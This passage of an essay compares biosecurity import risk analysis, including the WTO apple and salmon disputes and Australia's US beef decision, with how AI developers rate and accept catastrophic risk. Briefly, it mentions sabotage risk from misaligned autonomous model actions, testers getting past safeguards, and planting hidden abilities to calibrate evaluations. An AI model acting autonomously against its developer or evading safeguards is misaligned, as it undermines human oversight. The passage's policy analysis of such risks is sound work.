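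The rating also depends on how many steps the analyst divides a pathway into. An analyst who treats a pathway with a 10% chance of ending in harm as a single step will rate it Low. Another analyst might divide the same pathway into seven steps with a 72% chance each, which also multiply to 10%. Every step is then High, so the result is High. DAFF limits this problem by fixing the number of steps at four. AI pathways have no agreed number of steps, so someone who borrowed the table for one could raise the rating just by describing an attack in more detail.

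Other rule tables do worse. The one animal-health analysts use most often takes the lower of the two ratings, so a pathway of twenty Low steps is still rated Low. Some analysts have made stricter tables, which suit long pathways but can understate the risk of short ones. Others refuse to use a table and explain the overall rating in prose instead, because a table makes personal judgements look like science.

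Analysts also do not share a vocabulary. Published animal-health assessments use scales with four to seven levels. "High" means "expected to occur" in one scale and only that the event is "clearly a possibility" in another. A British scheme for non-native species rates anything below 10% in five years as "very unlikely", while Australia's "Very Low" has an upper limit of 5% for one year's trade. Two teams could therefore draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and still publish different ratings.

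Many published assessments also leave out the volume of trade, rating the chance that one animal or one consignment is infected without accounting for how many arrive. In a British assessment of H5N1 bird flu, the chance that any individual wild bird would bring in the virus was low, very low or negligible, but for a few species the overall risk was high because so many birds migrate. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rating only the risk from a single conversation. If one conversation in ten million leads to harm and people have a billion conversations with the model a year, it causes harm a hundred times a year.

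DAFF avoids the worst of this by considering a whole year's trade, and it reviews an analysis if the volume changes substantially. But its rating categories are too broad to reflect moderate growth. A yearly chance of 0.2% and one of 4% are both rated Very Low, so imports could grow twentyfold without changing the rating. Over twenty years, the lower yearly chance gives about a 4% chance of at least one incursion, and the higher gives about 56%.

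An analyst can remove several of these faults by converting the words into numbers, multiplying them, and converting only the final result back into words. NORA, the Finnish tool from the swine fever comparison, does this. The order of the steps then no longer matters, although a small change in an input can still change the word assigned to a result near a boundary. However, the analyst is now using numbers and has to defend them.

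### Apples from New Zealand

In 2006 Australia's biosecurity agency published a risk analysis of apples from New Zealand, which could carry fire blight (a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees), a fungal canker and a small leaf-eating midge. Australia later had to defend the numbers in that analysis at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand*, the WTO's Appellate Body described the analysis as "semi-quantitative" because it gave likelihoods in numbers and consequences in words.

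New Zealand argued that three choices had greatly inflated the result. Third World Network, an organisation that follows trade disputes, lists them: the maximum value for a "negligible" event was too high, the distribution was the wrong shape, and the trade forecast was too large.

Australia had represented "negligible" as any probability from zero to one in a million, all equally likely. The WTO panel found that this would tend to overstate the probability of negligible events. It suggested a triangular distribution instead, with the same maximum and zero as the most likely value. Powell (2013), in *How to model a negligible probability under the WTO sanitary and phytosanitary agreement?*, calculated that this change lowers the average from 5 to 3.3 in ten million. If the triangular distribution is right, the bias was modest.

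The maximum could matter far more than the shape of the distribution. Suppose Australia imports 100 million apples a year (an invented figure) and the chance of one step in the pathway is "negligible" for each apple. Australia's distribution implies that an average of 50 apples a year pass that step, and the panel's implies 33. If the true chance is 1 in 10 billion, the average is one apple in a hundred years, and both distributions are thousands of times too high. Changing the shape of the curve can't correct this, because "negligible" is the lowest word on the scale and has to cover every chance from one in a million down to zero. With enough apples, the differences within that range decide the result of the assessment.

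The panel also examined individual steps. For the first, Australia had assumed that the fire blight bacterium is present in every orchard that supplies the apples. *Australia to Appeal the Apples Panel Report* (2010) reproduces the panel's finding that the scientific evidence did not sufficiently support this assumption, and that the estimate was therefore not "coherent and objective". The panel could have made the same complaint about the evidence if Australia had written "always" instead of 100%.

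In August 2010 the panel found that all sixteen measures New Zealand had challenged broke the rules, as New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, records. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings that November. The WTO's members adopted both reports on 17 December, according to the University of Reading.

The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Final Import Risk Analysis Report for Apples from New Zealand* also led to an appeal within Australia. The appeal claimed that assigning numerical probabilities and counting only one year's trade had in effect changed the level of protection Australia had chosen. The appeal panel disallowed the claim.

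In its current method, DAFF still prints a range beside each word, including one in a million for Negligible, but says that the ranges only illustrate the boundaries and are not otherwise used in a qualitative analysis. It is unclear whether the apple ruling prompted this. The change makes the analysis harder to attack, because critics can no longer object to the shape of a distribution, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. New Zealand could identify the inflated maximum, and Powell could show how little the shape mattered, only because Australia had written its assumptions as numbers.

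### "Very low" in an AI risk report

AI developers have gone less far than Australia. In a 2025 report on sabotage, Anthropic assessed the risk that misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words. Anthropic supported the rating with a long written argument about the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring. Neither report appears to attach a probability range to "very low" or give a rule for combining the parts of the argument.

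A reader therefore can't tell whether the risk doubled between the two models, or even whether the phrase describes a risk or a likelihood. Australia accepts a Very Low *risk*, but on its matrix a Very Low *likelihood* of Extreme consequences is a Moderate risk, two levels higher. Australia's Very Low likelihood also includes chances as high as 5%, which would be alarming for a catastrophe. Anthropic presumably means something much smaller, but it would have to say so.

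OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk raises the same difficulty, since the phrase specifies no number and the company decides what is sufficient. Such wording may be the honest choice when developers know very little. But a developer could state a wide range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, without claiming to know more than it does. Outsiders could then ask what evidence rules out 1 in 100 a year.

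### Bands a factor of ten wide

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a middle course for AI. Assessors choose a probability band instead of an exact figure, which would be falsely precise for something unprecedented. Most bands cover a factor of ten. The top one runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. Each band applies to a stated period, such as one year or five.

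This suits rare disasters better than Australia's scale, which has three words for probabilities above 5% and only one for those between one in a million and one in a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues also define six levels of severity, starting at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents in money and other kinds of harm. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

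Because the bands have numbers, anyone can check the table. A 1% to 10% chance of at least 700 deaths is rated level 6, and so is a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of at least 500 million deaths. At those minimum death counts, the expected toll is 7 to 70 in the first case and 5 to 50 in the second, so the two ratings are consistent.

The same kind of check turns up mistakes. The lowest band begins at 1 in a trillion, which leaves no band for anything between that and 1 in 100 million. The band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 has rolling a double six three times in a row as an everyday example, but the chance of that is 1 in 46,656, which belongs two bands lower. An assessor who relied on the example would misjudge a risk by a factor of at least twenty. These errors are easy to repair, and a reader could find them only because the scale is numerical. If the band were labelled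 only "very low", nobody could show that the example was wrong by two levels.

Assessors have to combine bands with care because the uncertainty grows with each step. If each of five steps has a chance between 1% and 10%, the product lies anywhere between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000, a range five bands wide. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors estimate conditional probabilities along the pathway, so an assessor with better figures for some steps can multiply those and choose a band at the end.

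They also report the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that an average doesn't hide the worst one. But this ignores how the risks add up. If ten independent scenarios each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%, which belongs in a higher band than any of the ten. A separate table in their workbook counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem. It would be safer to combine scenarios that lead to similar harm before choosing a band for the total.

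## Acceptable risk: who sets it and how

Suppose everyone accepts an analyst's estimate that a year's beef imports have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak. An official still has to decide whether that is low enough, and Pharo sees no fully objective way to do so. Food safety rules often require a treatment that kills all but one in a million of the organisms in a product, but no experiment can show that a million-fold reduction is enough and a hundred-thousand-fold reduction is not. Import law lets the importing country choose the acceptable level of risk, within limits, while AI developers mostly choose it themselves.

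### From ten units of risk to four

Pharo explains the choice of measure with an example in which analysts assess an import's risk at 10 units and the importing country accepts 4. Officials choose the available measure that reduces the risk to 4. The acceptable risk is the 4 units that remain, and the appropriate level of protection (ALOP), as Pharo uses the term, is the 6 units that the measure removes. For an import assessed at 7 units, the acceptable risk would still be 4, but the country would need only 3 units of protection.

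Many governments treat the two terms as synonyms, as the SPS Agreement notes, and use "ALOP" for the risk that remains. In that usage, a country with a high level of protection accepts little risk.

If each unit stands for $1 million of expected loss a year, the country accepts an expected loss of $4 million a year in exchange for the benefits of trade.

Even a figure like that would not settle every decision. Suppose the assessed risk is $10 million a year, with a range of $3 million to $30 million. A measure that removes 60% of the risk leaves $4 million as the best estimate and $12 million at the upper end. Whether the import is acceptable depends on which of these two figures the country compares with its limit. The limit also applies to each import separately, so twenty imports that each just meet it add up to an expected loss of $80 million a year, a total that perhaps nobody has agreed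 to.

### What the trade rules require

The SPS Agreement requires a risk assessment (Articles 2.2 and 5.1) and also limits how a country may pursue its chosen level of protection. The country must avoid arbitrary differences in the levels it applies to comparable situations if they lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade (Article 5.5). Its measures must not restrict trade more than necessary (Article 5.6). A country breaks this last rule if another measure is feasible, achieves the country's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. The complaining country has to show all three.

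In Pharo's example, a ban would cut the risk from 10 units to 0. If deboning the meat cuts it to 4 and the country accepts 4, the ban is too strict. The country could defend its ban by declaring that it accepts no risk at all, but the consistency rule would then require it to explain every other import it allows, and hardly any country could trade on those terms.

Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when evidence is thin. Murray sees the precautionary principle reflected there, though the principle does not override the duty to base measures on a risk assessment.

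### Salmon, bait and aquarium fish

In the 1990s, Canada used the consistency rule to challenge Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen Canadian salmon. Australia had banned the salmon because it could carry fish diseases. But it admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait, both of which could carry some of the same diseases, even though bait goes straight into the water and most salmon goes to a kitchen.

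In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that two imports are comparable if either their diseases or the consequences of those diseases are similar, and that the imports need to share only one disease of concern. Australia had argued that both the diseases and the consequences must be similar. The evidence suggested that imported bait and ornamental fish were at least as risky as the salmon, so Australia could not justify treating the salmon so much more strictly.

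Canada also had to show that the difference was a disguised restriction on trade. The panel that first heard the case had found several warning signs, and the Appellate Body accepted most of them. The gap between a ban and almost free entry was large, and Australia had no adequate risk assessment behind the ban. A 1995 draft report had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the 1996 final report recommended keeping the ban without explaining the change. The panel suspected pressure from Australia's salmon industry. It also doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon within the country as strictly as imports, though the Appellate Body gave this little weight. The Appellate Body rejected one further factor because it repeated another.

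This argument doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk Australia should accept. If Australia accepts the bait, and the salmon is no riskier, then the salmon is also within Australia's limit, whatever that limit is. However, the argument doesn't show which rule to change. Australia could have become consistent by admitting the salmon or by tightening its controls on bait and ornamental fish.

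The Appellate Body held that the level of protection is the country's "prerogative". The panel had inferred Australia's level from the strictness of its measure, a ban, which implies zero risk, but Australia had said that it was not aiming for zero. The Appellate Body therefore distinguished the objective, which the country chooses, from the measure used to reach it, which others may challenge. It added that a country need not state its level as a number, but may not be so vague that nobody can tell whether a milder measure would achieve it.

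The two governments settled in May 2000. Raby's *Dispute Settlement*, the Australian ambassador's letter setting out the terms, lists the sale of raw scraps of imported salmon to bait shops as an unacceptable risk, although the same fish can be acceptable as food.

### "Very low", but not zero

Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015 defines the country's ALOP as a high level of protection aimed at reducing biosecurity risks to "a very low level, but not to ...". Australia used almost the same words in the salmon case nearly thirty years ago, so the definition has not become more precise since then.

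Pharo wrote in 2006 that no WTO member had defined its appropriate level of protection (ALOP) clearly enough to apply it in the way the SPS Agreement envisaged. Australia can nevertheless apply its ALOP in practice, because its analysts use a matrix that converts their ratings into a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. DAFF's *Fresh (chilled or frozen) beef and beef products for human consumption* describes a 2023 review of lumpy skin disease, which found that the risk from muscle meat was very low and met the ALOP, but that the evidence did not show that the risk from other tissues was low enough.

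But Pharo says the Agreement's drafters intended to use one scale to quantify both the risk and the effect of each measure, and this falls short of that. An outsider can check whether Australian analysts followed their matrix, but not whether a "very low" risk means an expected loss of $1 million a year or $100 million. No other country appears to have published a measurable level either. Pharo's claim therefore still seems strictly true, though a level stated in words has proved more usable than the claim might suggest.

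Vagueness also shifts power to the analysts. Pharo notes that they are almost always the first to judge whether a risk matters, which in effect makes them the decision-makers. The public's acceptance of this depends largely on its trust in the analysts.

### American beef in July 2025

Australia banned American beef in 2003, after the United States found BSE in its herd. Australia reopened its market in 2019, but only to beef from cattle that had lived in the United States since birth. American exporters did not take up the offer. In 2020 the United States asked Australia to also accept beef from cattle born in Canada or Mexico and slaughtered in the United States. Australia agreed on 24 July 2025, as DAFF's *2025-A04* (2025) announced.

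The review behind the decision, DAFF's *Fresh (chilled or frozen) beef and beef products* (2025), assessed whether this beef would be riskier than beef from cattle born in the United States. The reasoning was much the same as in the salmon case. Australia had already accepted beef from American-born cattle, so it could accept anything no riskier without specifying how low "very low" is. For each disease, DAFF compared the chance of entry and, if it was no higher, kept the earlier conclusion, because a disease's effects in Australia don't depend on where the cow was born.

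This saves work, but the new conclusion can be no better than the old one. The comparison also requires data. DAFF did not know how common one drug-resistant strain of *Salmonella* was in Mexican cattle, so it assumed that the rate was the same as in the United States, which was the point in question. The assumption probably did not affect the conclusion, because DAFF already rated the strain's chance of entry from American cattle as high and found the overall risk negligible because of the later steps.

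SBS News' *The big biosecurity question at the centre of Australia's US beef move* quotes Michael Ward, a veterinary public health expert at the University of Sydney, who did not think it reasonable to believe that all three countries carry the same risk. By DAFF's figures, the cattle that the United States imports from Mexico each year equal about 3.7% of the number it slaughters. If Mexican cattle were ten times as likely as the others to carry some disease (an invented figure), the average risk per carcass would rise by roughly a third. Ward would then be right that the risk had gone up, but it could still be very low, as DAFF concluded. The law requires only that the risk be low enough, although DAFF set out to show that it was no greater than before.

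Most of the suspicion concerned the timing. In April 2025 President Trump complained that Australia refused American beef while selling the United States US$3 billion of its own, and he put a 10% tariff on many Australian goods. Reporters asked Julie Collins, the Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, whether it was a coincidence that a ten-year process had ended a few months later, and she replied that the decision was "purely based on science" (*Doorstop at Parliament House*, 2025). Ward thought the decision looked driven by trade, and David Littleproud, leader of the opposition Nationals, said the government seemed to have given up biosecurity to appease Trump. Don Farrell, the trade minister, denied any link.

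The public evidence fits a more modest suspicion, that politicians chose when to release the review. Its stated publication date is March 2025, which suggests that the analysts had largely finished before Trump's complaint in April. They also had a technical reason to finish in 2025, because the United States had tightened its rules for tracing Canadian and Mexican cattle that winter. But a March date makes the wait until July harder to explain. Internal papers that DAFF later released include a draft answer attributing the delay to consultation and practical arrangements, and another saying that the scientific review does not consider tariffs. Both answers could be true even if politicians chose the release date. These documents don't show that trade pressure changed a rating, though they could hardly rule it out.

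An outside review, which farm groups requested (Barker, 2025), might have settled more. In a statement on Beef Central, the industry argued that every significant risk assessment in the past twenty years or so had received independent scrutiny. The Senate voted down an inquiry on 31 July, according to David Littleproud's *Greens vote down US Beef Senate Inquiry* (2025). Critics had an earlier chance to object when DAFF consulted on a draft in 2024. DAFF received five submissions, including one from Cattle Australia, whose chief executive later complained about a lack of proper consultation.

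The episode exposes a gap in the SPS rules. Canada could get an outside review of the salmon ban because the WTO hears complaints that a measure is too strict, but a country's own farmers cannot complain to the WTO that a measure is too lax. Australian cattle farmers therefore had to turn to their own parliament.

So far the decision has barely changed how much beef Australia imports, although Trump predicted that the United States would "sell so much" to Australia. Condon (2026), in *US beef exports to Australia barely raise a blip on the radar*, reports that Australia imported less than 850 kilograms of American beef and offal in thirteen months, because American beef was close to record prices. At that volume the risk is tiny, whoever is right about Mexican cattle. But the permission will remain if prices fall, so the low volume is little evidence of whether DAFF was right to grant it.

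### Setting a limit for AI

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires something similar to an ALOP from each developer that signs it. The developer must set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, justify them, and allow a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. The criteria are usually measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do. A developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. The code doesn't set a numerical level of acceptable risk, so each developer chooses its own, as each country does under the SPS Agreement.

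Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, propose stating the limit directly as a risk threshold, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those for decisions.

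As an invented example, suppose that each year 50 criminal groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage, which is a total chance of about 0.5%. The developer allows a release to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that total. A model that raises each group's chance by a fifth adds 0.1 points, so it is at the capability threshold and the developer can still release it without safeguards. A model that triples each group's chance would add 1 point, so the developer needs safeguards that deny its help to at least 90% of the groups.

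The calculation gives a reason for both the capability threshold and the strength of the safeguards, and outsiders can dispute each input. If there are 500 groups instead of 50, even the weaker model would be ten times over the limit. If a developer writes only "we will add safeguards when a model can find serious software flaws", outsiders have no comparable inputs to dispute.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar order. The developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, then translates this into test results that should trigger action and targets its safeguards must meet.

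No leading developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe by late 2026. Some documents do quantify the harm. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions establish which disasters count, but not whether a 1 in 100 chance of one is acceptable. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks doesn't specify an acceptable probability either, much like Australia's "very low" standard.

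Developers have a fair reason to hesitate. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 3,000 would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 even though its true risk might be 1 in 300. A developer under pressure could also adjust its assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit. But a developer that describes risk only in words can skew its judgement just as easily, and outsiders would find that harder to detect. A published limit would be useful even with poor estimates, provided the developer also states whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of the range.

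### Who gains and who bears the risk

According to Pharo, the main theoretical objection to using economics to set acceptable risk is that the people who gain are often not the people who bear the risk. A few cattle farmers may profit from importing live animals while all cattle farmers face the risk of disease, a difference that average and net benefits hide.

The difference affects the level of risk each party would choose. Suppose a developer expects to make $500 million from a model that might cause a $100 billion disaster, and can pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. If the developer considers only its own money, releasing the model is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is below 10%. If users gain another $1 billion, the release is worthwhile for society as a whole only if that chance is below 1.5%. People who would suffer from the disaster but never use the model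 might reasonably want an even lower limit.

A developer's staff would also suffer in a pandemic, and a disaster would ruin the company's reputation, so its real limit is probably well below 10%. But competition pushes that limit up. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, the limit depends partly on what the least careful competitor does.

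The WTO lets each country set its own level of acceptable risk, but this is a poor argument for letting each AI developer do the same. Australia's government, like a developer, weighs gains against risks, and may have done so under pressure from the US. However, the farmers who would lose their herds can vote that government out. Most of the people who would bear the risk of a frontier model have no say over the company that releases it, and many live in other countries.

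Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds. Until regulators do so, a developer has to use some limit, and it is better if the developer publishes it. It seems reasonable for the developer to propose the technical criteria, since it knows the model best, and for a government to decide how large a chance of disaster the public should bear. Governments could start with the worst harms, such as a pandemic, because limits on those matter most and the public is least likely to disagree about whether to have them.

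### Acting on incomplete evidence

Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody can tell whether a model meets the limit. In DAFF's lumpy skin disease review, weak evidence counted against the import. Article 5.7 allows countries to do this for a limited time if they have some relevant information and keep looking for more.

A draft American bill would instead have put the burden of proof on the government, which could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite a different provision, one that would have overridden some state laws.

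The two approaches lead to different decisions about a model that nobody understands well. Suppose holding a model back for two months of tests would cost $50 million, and the tests would reliably reveal a danger that could otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. Holding the model back is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is more than 1 in 200. A government that puts the chance at 1 in 100 should therefore wait for the tests, but it could hardly persuade a judge that catastrophe is imminent. If the tests would find the danger only half the time, the break-even chance doubles to 1 in 100.

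One good reason to involve a court is that a government could use a vague safety concern to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a competitor, much as Australia may have used fish diseases to protect its salmon industry. The word "imminent" also makes sense for a permanent ban, which does far more damage than a two-month delay if the suspicion is wrong. The standard of evidence could be low for a short hold and much higher for a long one.

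A provisional measure for AI would need a stricter timetable than import law provides. Australia took five years to answer the American request of 2020, and a model would be long obsolete by then. A hold on a model's release could expire after sixty days, for example, unless the government produces new evidence. The duty to find information would also have to change, because an importing country can commission its own research on a virus, but most of the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to its developer. To keep the developer from withholding evidence until the hold expires, the hold period should start only once the developer has given the testers access.

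### Consistency without an agreed number

People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still use the salmon argument. Suppose a developer runs the same tests on two models intended for the same customers. The first completes 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and testers get past its safeguards in 20% of attempts. The second completes 50 tasks, and testers get past its safeguards in 10% of attempts. If the developer releases the first but withholds the second because of its cyber risk, its decisions are inconsistent whatever risk limit it applies, unless it can point to a relevant difference that the tests missed. It should either release the second model or protect the first one better.

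Like a ranking of exporters, the comparison still holds when errors affect both models equally. But if the second model completes 70 tasks instead of 50, it is more capable as well as better protected, and the developer has to estimate which difference matters more. The rule is clear only when one model is at least as safe as the other in every respect that matters.

The warning signs from the salmon case also have counterparts in AI:

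| *Australia – Salmon* | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| A ban on salmon, but easy entry for bait that was at least as risky | Strict review of a closed model, but none of an equally capable open one |
| No adequate risk assessment behind the ban | A decision on release without a published estimate of the risk |
| A final report that reversed the draft without explanation | A final safety report that drops a warning from the draft |
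| Doubts about controls on salmon within Australia | Strict limits for customers, but loose ones for the developer's own staff |

The White House's voluntary framework fits the first row, since it covers certain closed models but not open ones. For the third row, outside evaluators would need to see the drafts, which developers rarely publish. None of these signs proves bad faith. Staff may use a model with fewer restrictions because there are fewer staff than outside users and the company can monitor them. But the developer should then be able to show that the monitoring makes up for the looser restrictions.

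In trade law, the rule mainly protects exporters from a country that is too strict, whereas in AI the greater worry is a developer that is too lenient with its own most profitable model. A regulator would therefore look for cases where a company holds back a minor research model over a risk but releases its flagship with a greater one. Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation for that difference.

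The rule could also do harm if developers applied it to one another, because after one reckless release, any model that is no worse would have to be accepted too. The SPS Agreement avoids this by comparing a country's decisions only with its own other decisions. Canada could point to the bait that Australia admitted, but not to bait that another country admitted. Likewise, a developer should be held to its own decisions, and a regulator to its decisions about all the developers it oversees. If either finds that an earlier release was a mistake, it should tighten the rules for that model where it still can, rather than lower the standard for the next one.

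A developer that is equally careless with every model would pass the test. So would one that releases twenty models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster per year, even though their combined chance is about 2% per year if the risks are independent. To catch these cases, somebody has to set an upper limit on the total risk, but the limit need not be precise. A government that could agree only that the yearly chance should be below 1 in 1,000 would still have grounds to object to 2%.

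## Safeguards, inspection and trust in the exporter

According to DAFF's *Biosecurity Import Risk Analysis Guidelines* (2026), Australian analysts assess an import's unrestricted risk, the risk with no safeguards in place, before choosing any safeguards. If that risk is too high, they look for safeguards to reduce it, and Australia refuses the goods if none reduces it enough.

Option evaluation is the Code's term for choosing measures. The OIE expects analysts to recalculate the risk with each measure included, assess whether the measure is technically, operationally and economically feasible, and keep auditing it once in force.

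### Four measures for a thousand cattle

In the earlier example of 1,000 cattle from many herds, 0.1% of animals are infected. Without any measures, there is a 63% chance that at least one infected animal arrives. If the importing country accepts a 1% chance per shipment, a test that misses 5% of infected animals is not enough, because it still leaves a 4.9% chance. Officials need another measure, either instead of the test or on top of it.

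| Measure (invented figures) | Branch it changes | Chance that an infected animal gets in | The same, with testing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63% | 4.9% |
| Quarantine in which 90% of infected animals fall ill | Whether anyone notices the infection | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Treatment that cures 70% of infected animals | Whether the animal is still infected on arrival | 26% | 1.5% |
| Buying from a zone with a tenth as much infection | Whether the animal is infected to begin with | 9.5% | 0.5% |

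No single measure meets the limit, but testing combined with either quarantine or purchase from the cleaner zone does. The importing country should accept whichever combination restricts trade less. Even a zone officially free of a disease may have undetected infection, so its value in the table is not zero.

The last column assumes that the measures fail independently. If the test mostly misses animals infected a few days earlier, adding quarantine works better than the column shows, because those animals fall ill in quarantine. If the test misses silent carriers, which never look ill, quarantine misses them too and the chance stays at 4.9%. Quarantine also changes a later branch, because it keeps imported animals away from local herds while vets watch them.

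### Who signs the certificate

Vets in the exporting country carry out many of these measures, and the importing country sees only a certificate. Suppose those vets sign for all 1,000 cattle but skip the test on a tenth of them. The chance that an infected animal gets in rises from 4.9% to 13.5%. Even with a perfect test, the chance would be 9.5%, because 100 cattle would still go untested.

For this reason, analysts evaluate the exporting country's veterinary services along with the disease. The Code lists this evaluation as an input to both hazard identification and the entry assessment. The evaluation matters for zones as well as tests, because a zone stays free of disease only if someone controls which animals move into it and checks for new cases.

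An importing country can also inspect the goods itself, but checking everything is slow and expensive. Britain scales its checks to the risk. Its guidance for imports from outside the EU, *Check import risk categories, inspection rates and related rules for animals*, was last revised in April 2025. Officials inspect every consignment of high-risk goods. They inspect medium-risk goods at baseline rates of 1%, 10–15% or 30%, depending on how serious a breach of the import conditions would be. Low-risk goods get no routine checks and need only a commercial document from the supplier. The other categories normally need a health certificate from the exporting country's authorities.

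The rates also depend on outbreaks, treatments and the compliance history of the exporter and the importing business. Factors other than risk also affect the rates. For example, trade agreements set separate rules for sheep meat from New Zealand.

At the 1% rate, 99 consignments out of 100 enter without a physical check, so Britain relies mostly on the foreign vet's signature. If an exporter breaks the rules in one consignment in ten, on average about 1,000 consignments will arrive before officials open a bad one. At the 30% rate, about 33 will. A clean record at the lowest rate is therefore weak evidence that the exporter complies. Britain can tolerate this because it reserves the 1% rate for goods where a breach would probably be manageable.

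AI developers scale their tests in a similar way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three levels of effort. For a model well behind the frontier, testers compare it with earlier models on automated benchmarks, which takes days. For a model near a capability threshold, they look for particular skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, which takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something worrying. The most demanding tests simulate large parts of an attack, often with novices working with and without the model, and take too many resources to repeat for every release.

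A regulator should vary how deeply it checks each frontier model rather than spot-check one in a hundred, because developers release few such models and a single one could do great damage. The developer's record could count here too, so that a company whose last report missed a serious problem would face longer tests by outsiders. Unlike companies that export to Britain, which cannot choose their own inspection rate, AI developers still largely choose how thoroughly to test their own models.

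### What the measures become in AI

A capability evaluation is like a diagnostic test with an unknown miss rate. Laboratories learn how often a test misses an infection by using it on animals they know to be infected. Testers of a new AI model have no such reference, and the Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons to be cautious when they find no dangerous capability. They may have tested the wrong skill. The model may pass later with tools that don't exist yet. Attackers may combine two models that each fail alone. A trial can also overstate the risk if it gives novices a laboratory and a clear goal, because this removes obstacles that real attackers would face.

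A developer could estimate the miss rate by training some models to have a hidden ability, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking testers to pick them out. If the testers found 18 of the 20 altered models, the best estimate of the test's sensitivity would be 90%, though the result would be consistent with anything from about 68% to 99%. Most risk estimates currently have no such calibration, and this one would be rough because a planted ability might be easier to find than one that emerges by itself.

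Usage filters serve the role of treatment, but they work only while people use the model through the developer's servers, whereas matured beef stays safer wherever it goes. A filter is closer to a fence around an infected animal. Moonshot AI's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits is more like treatment, because the change is in the weights and goes with every copy. However, further training could restore that ability, while cooking beef differently cannot restore live virus.

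Developers can keep dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more infectious, out of the training data, which is the closest equivalent to buying from a disease-free zone. This measure acts on the first branch, before any test or filter. It is also the easiest to undo by accident, because a model with internet access can look up what its developer left out.

A developer has to recalculate the risk whichever safeguards it chooses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some company frameworks list the safeguards needed for a capability, while others require reassessing the overall risk with the safeguards in place. Relying on the list alone is like ordering quarantine for imported animals without checking whether quarantine is enough.

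### Staged release as quarantine

Developers can give a model to outside testers, trusted partners or a limited number of users before general release. As in quarantine, they watch for problems while few others are exposed. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

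Staged release works best against misuse by people with few resources, because they usually need wide access to a model before they become a serious danger. It does less about a model that acts on its own, because such a model can cause trouble inside the company developing it. As the Frontier Model Forum also points out, being able to change a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, since monitoring doesn't help if the first sign of a problem is the disaster itself.

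The comparison with quarantine fails because nobody knows how long to observe an AI model. Vets can set a quarantine period because they have seen many infected animals and know how long each disease takes to show. Cattle with foot-and-mouth disease, for example, usually fall ill within two weeks. Suppose a group of cattle has a 1% chance of being infected, and 99.9% of infected groups would show signs during quarantine. If every animal stays healthy throughout, the chance that the group is infected falls to about 1 in 100,000. This calculation depends on the 99.9% figure, and there is no equivalent figure for AI. A model may misbehave on the first day, or only a year later when somebody gives it a new tool.

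Cattle can carry mad cow disease for around five years before they show signs, so no practical quarantine would reveal it. Vets rely instead on controlling cattle feed and removing the brain and spinal cord at slaughter. If an AI model's abilities or tendencies could stay hidden for a long time, limiting what the model can access is probably better protection than waiting longer.

Quarantine also relies on officials being able to refuse or trace the animals afterwards. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. Any waiting period for an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication, and testing during that period has to catch every fault.

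### The model that OpenAI held back

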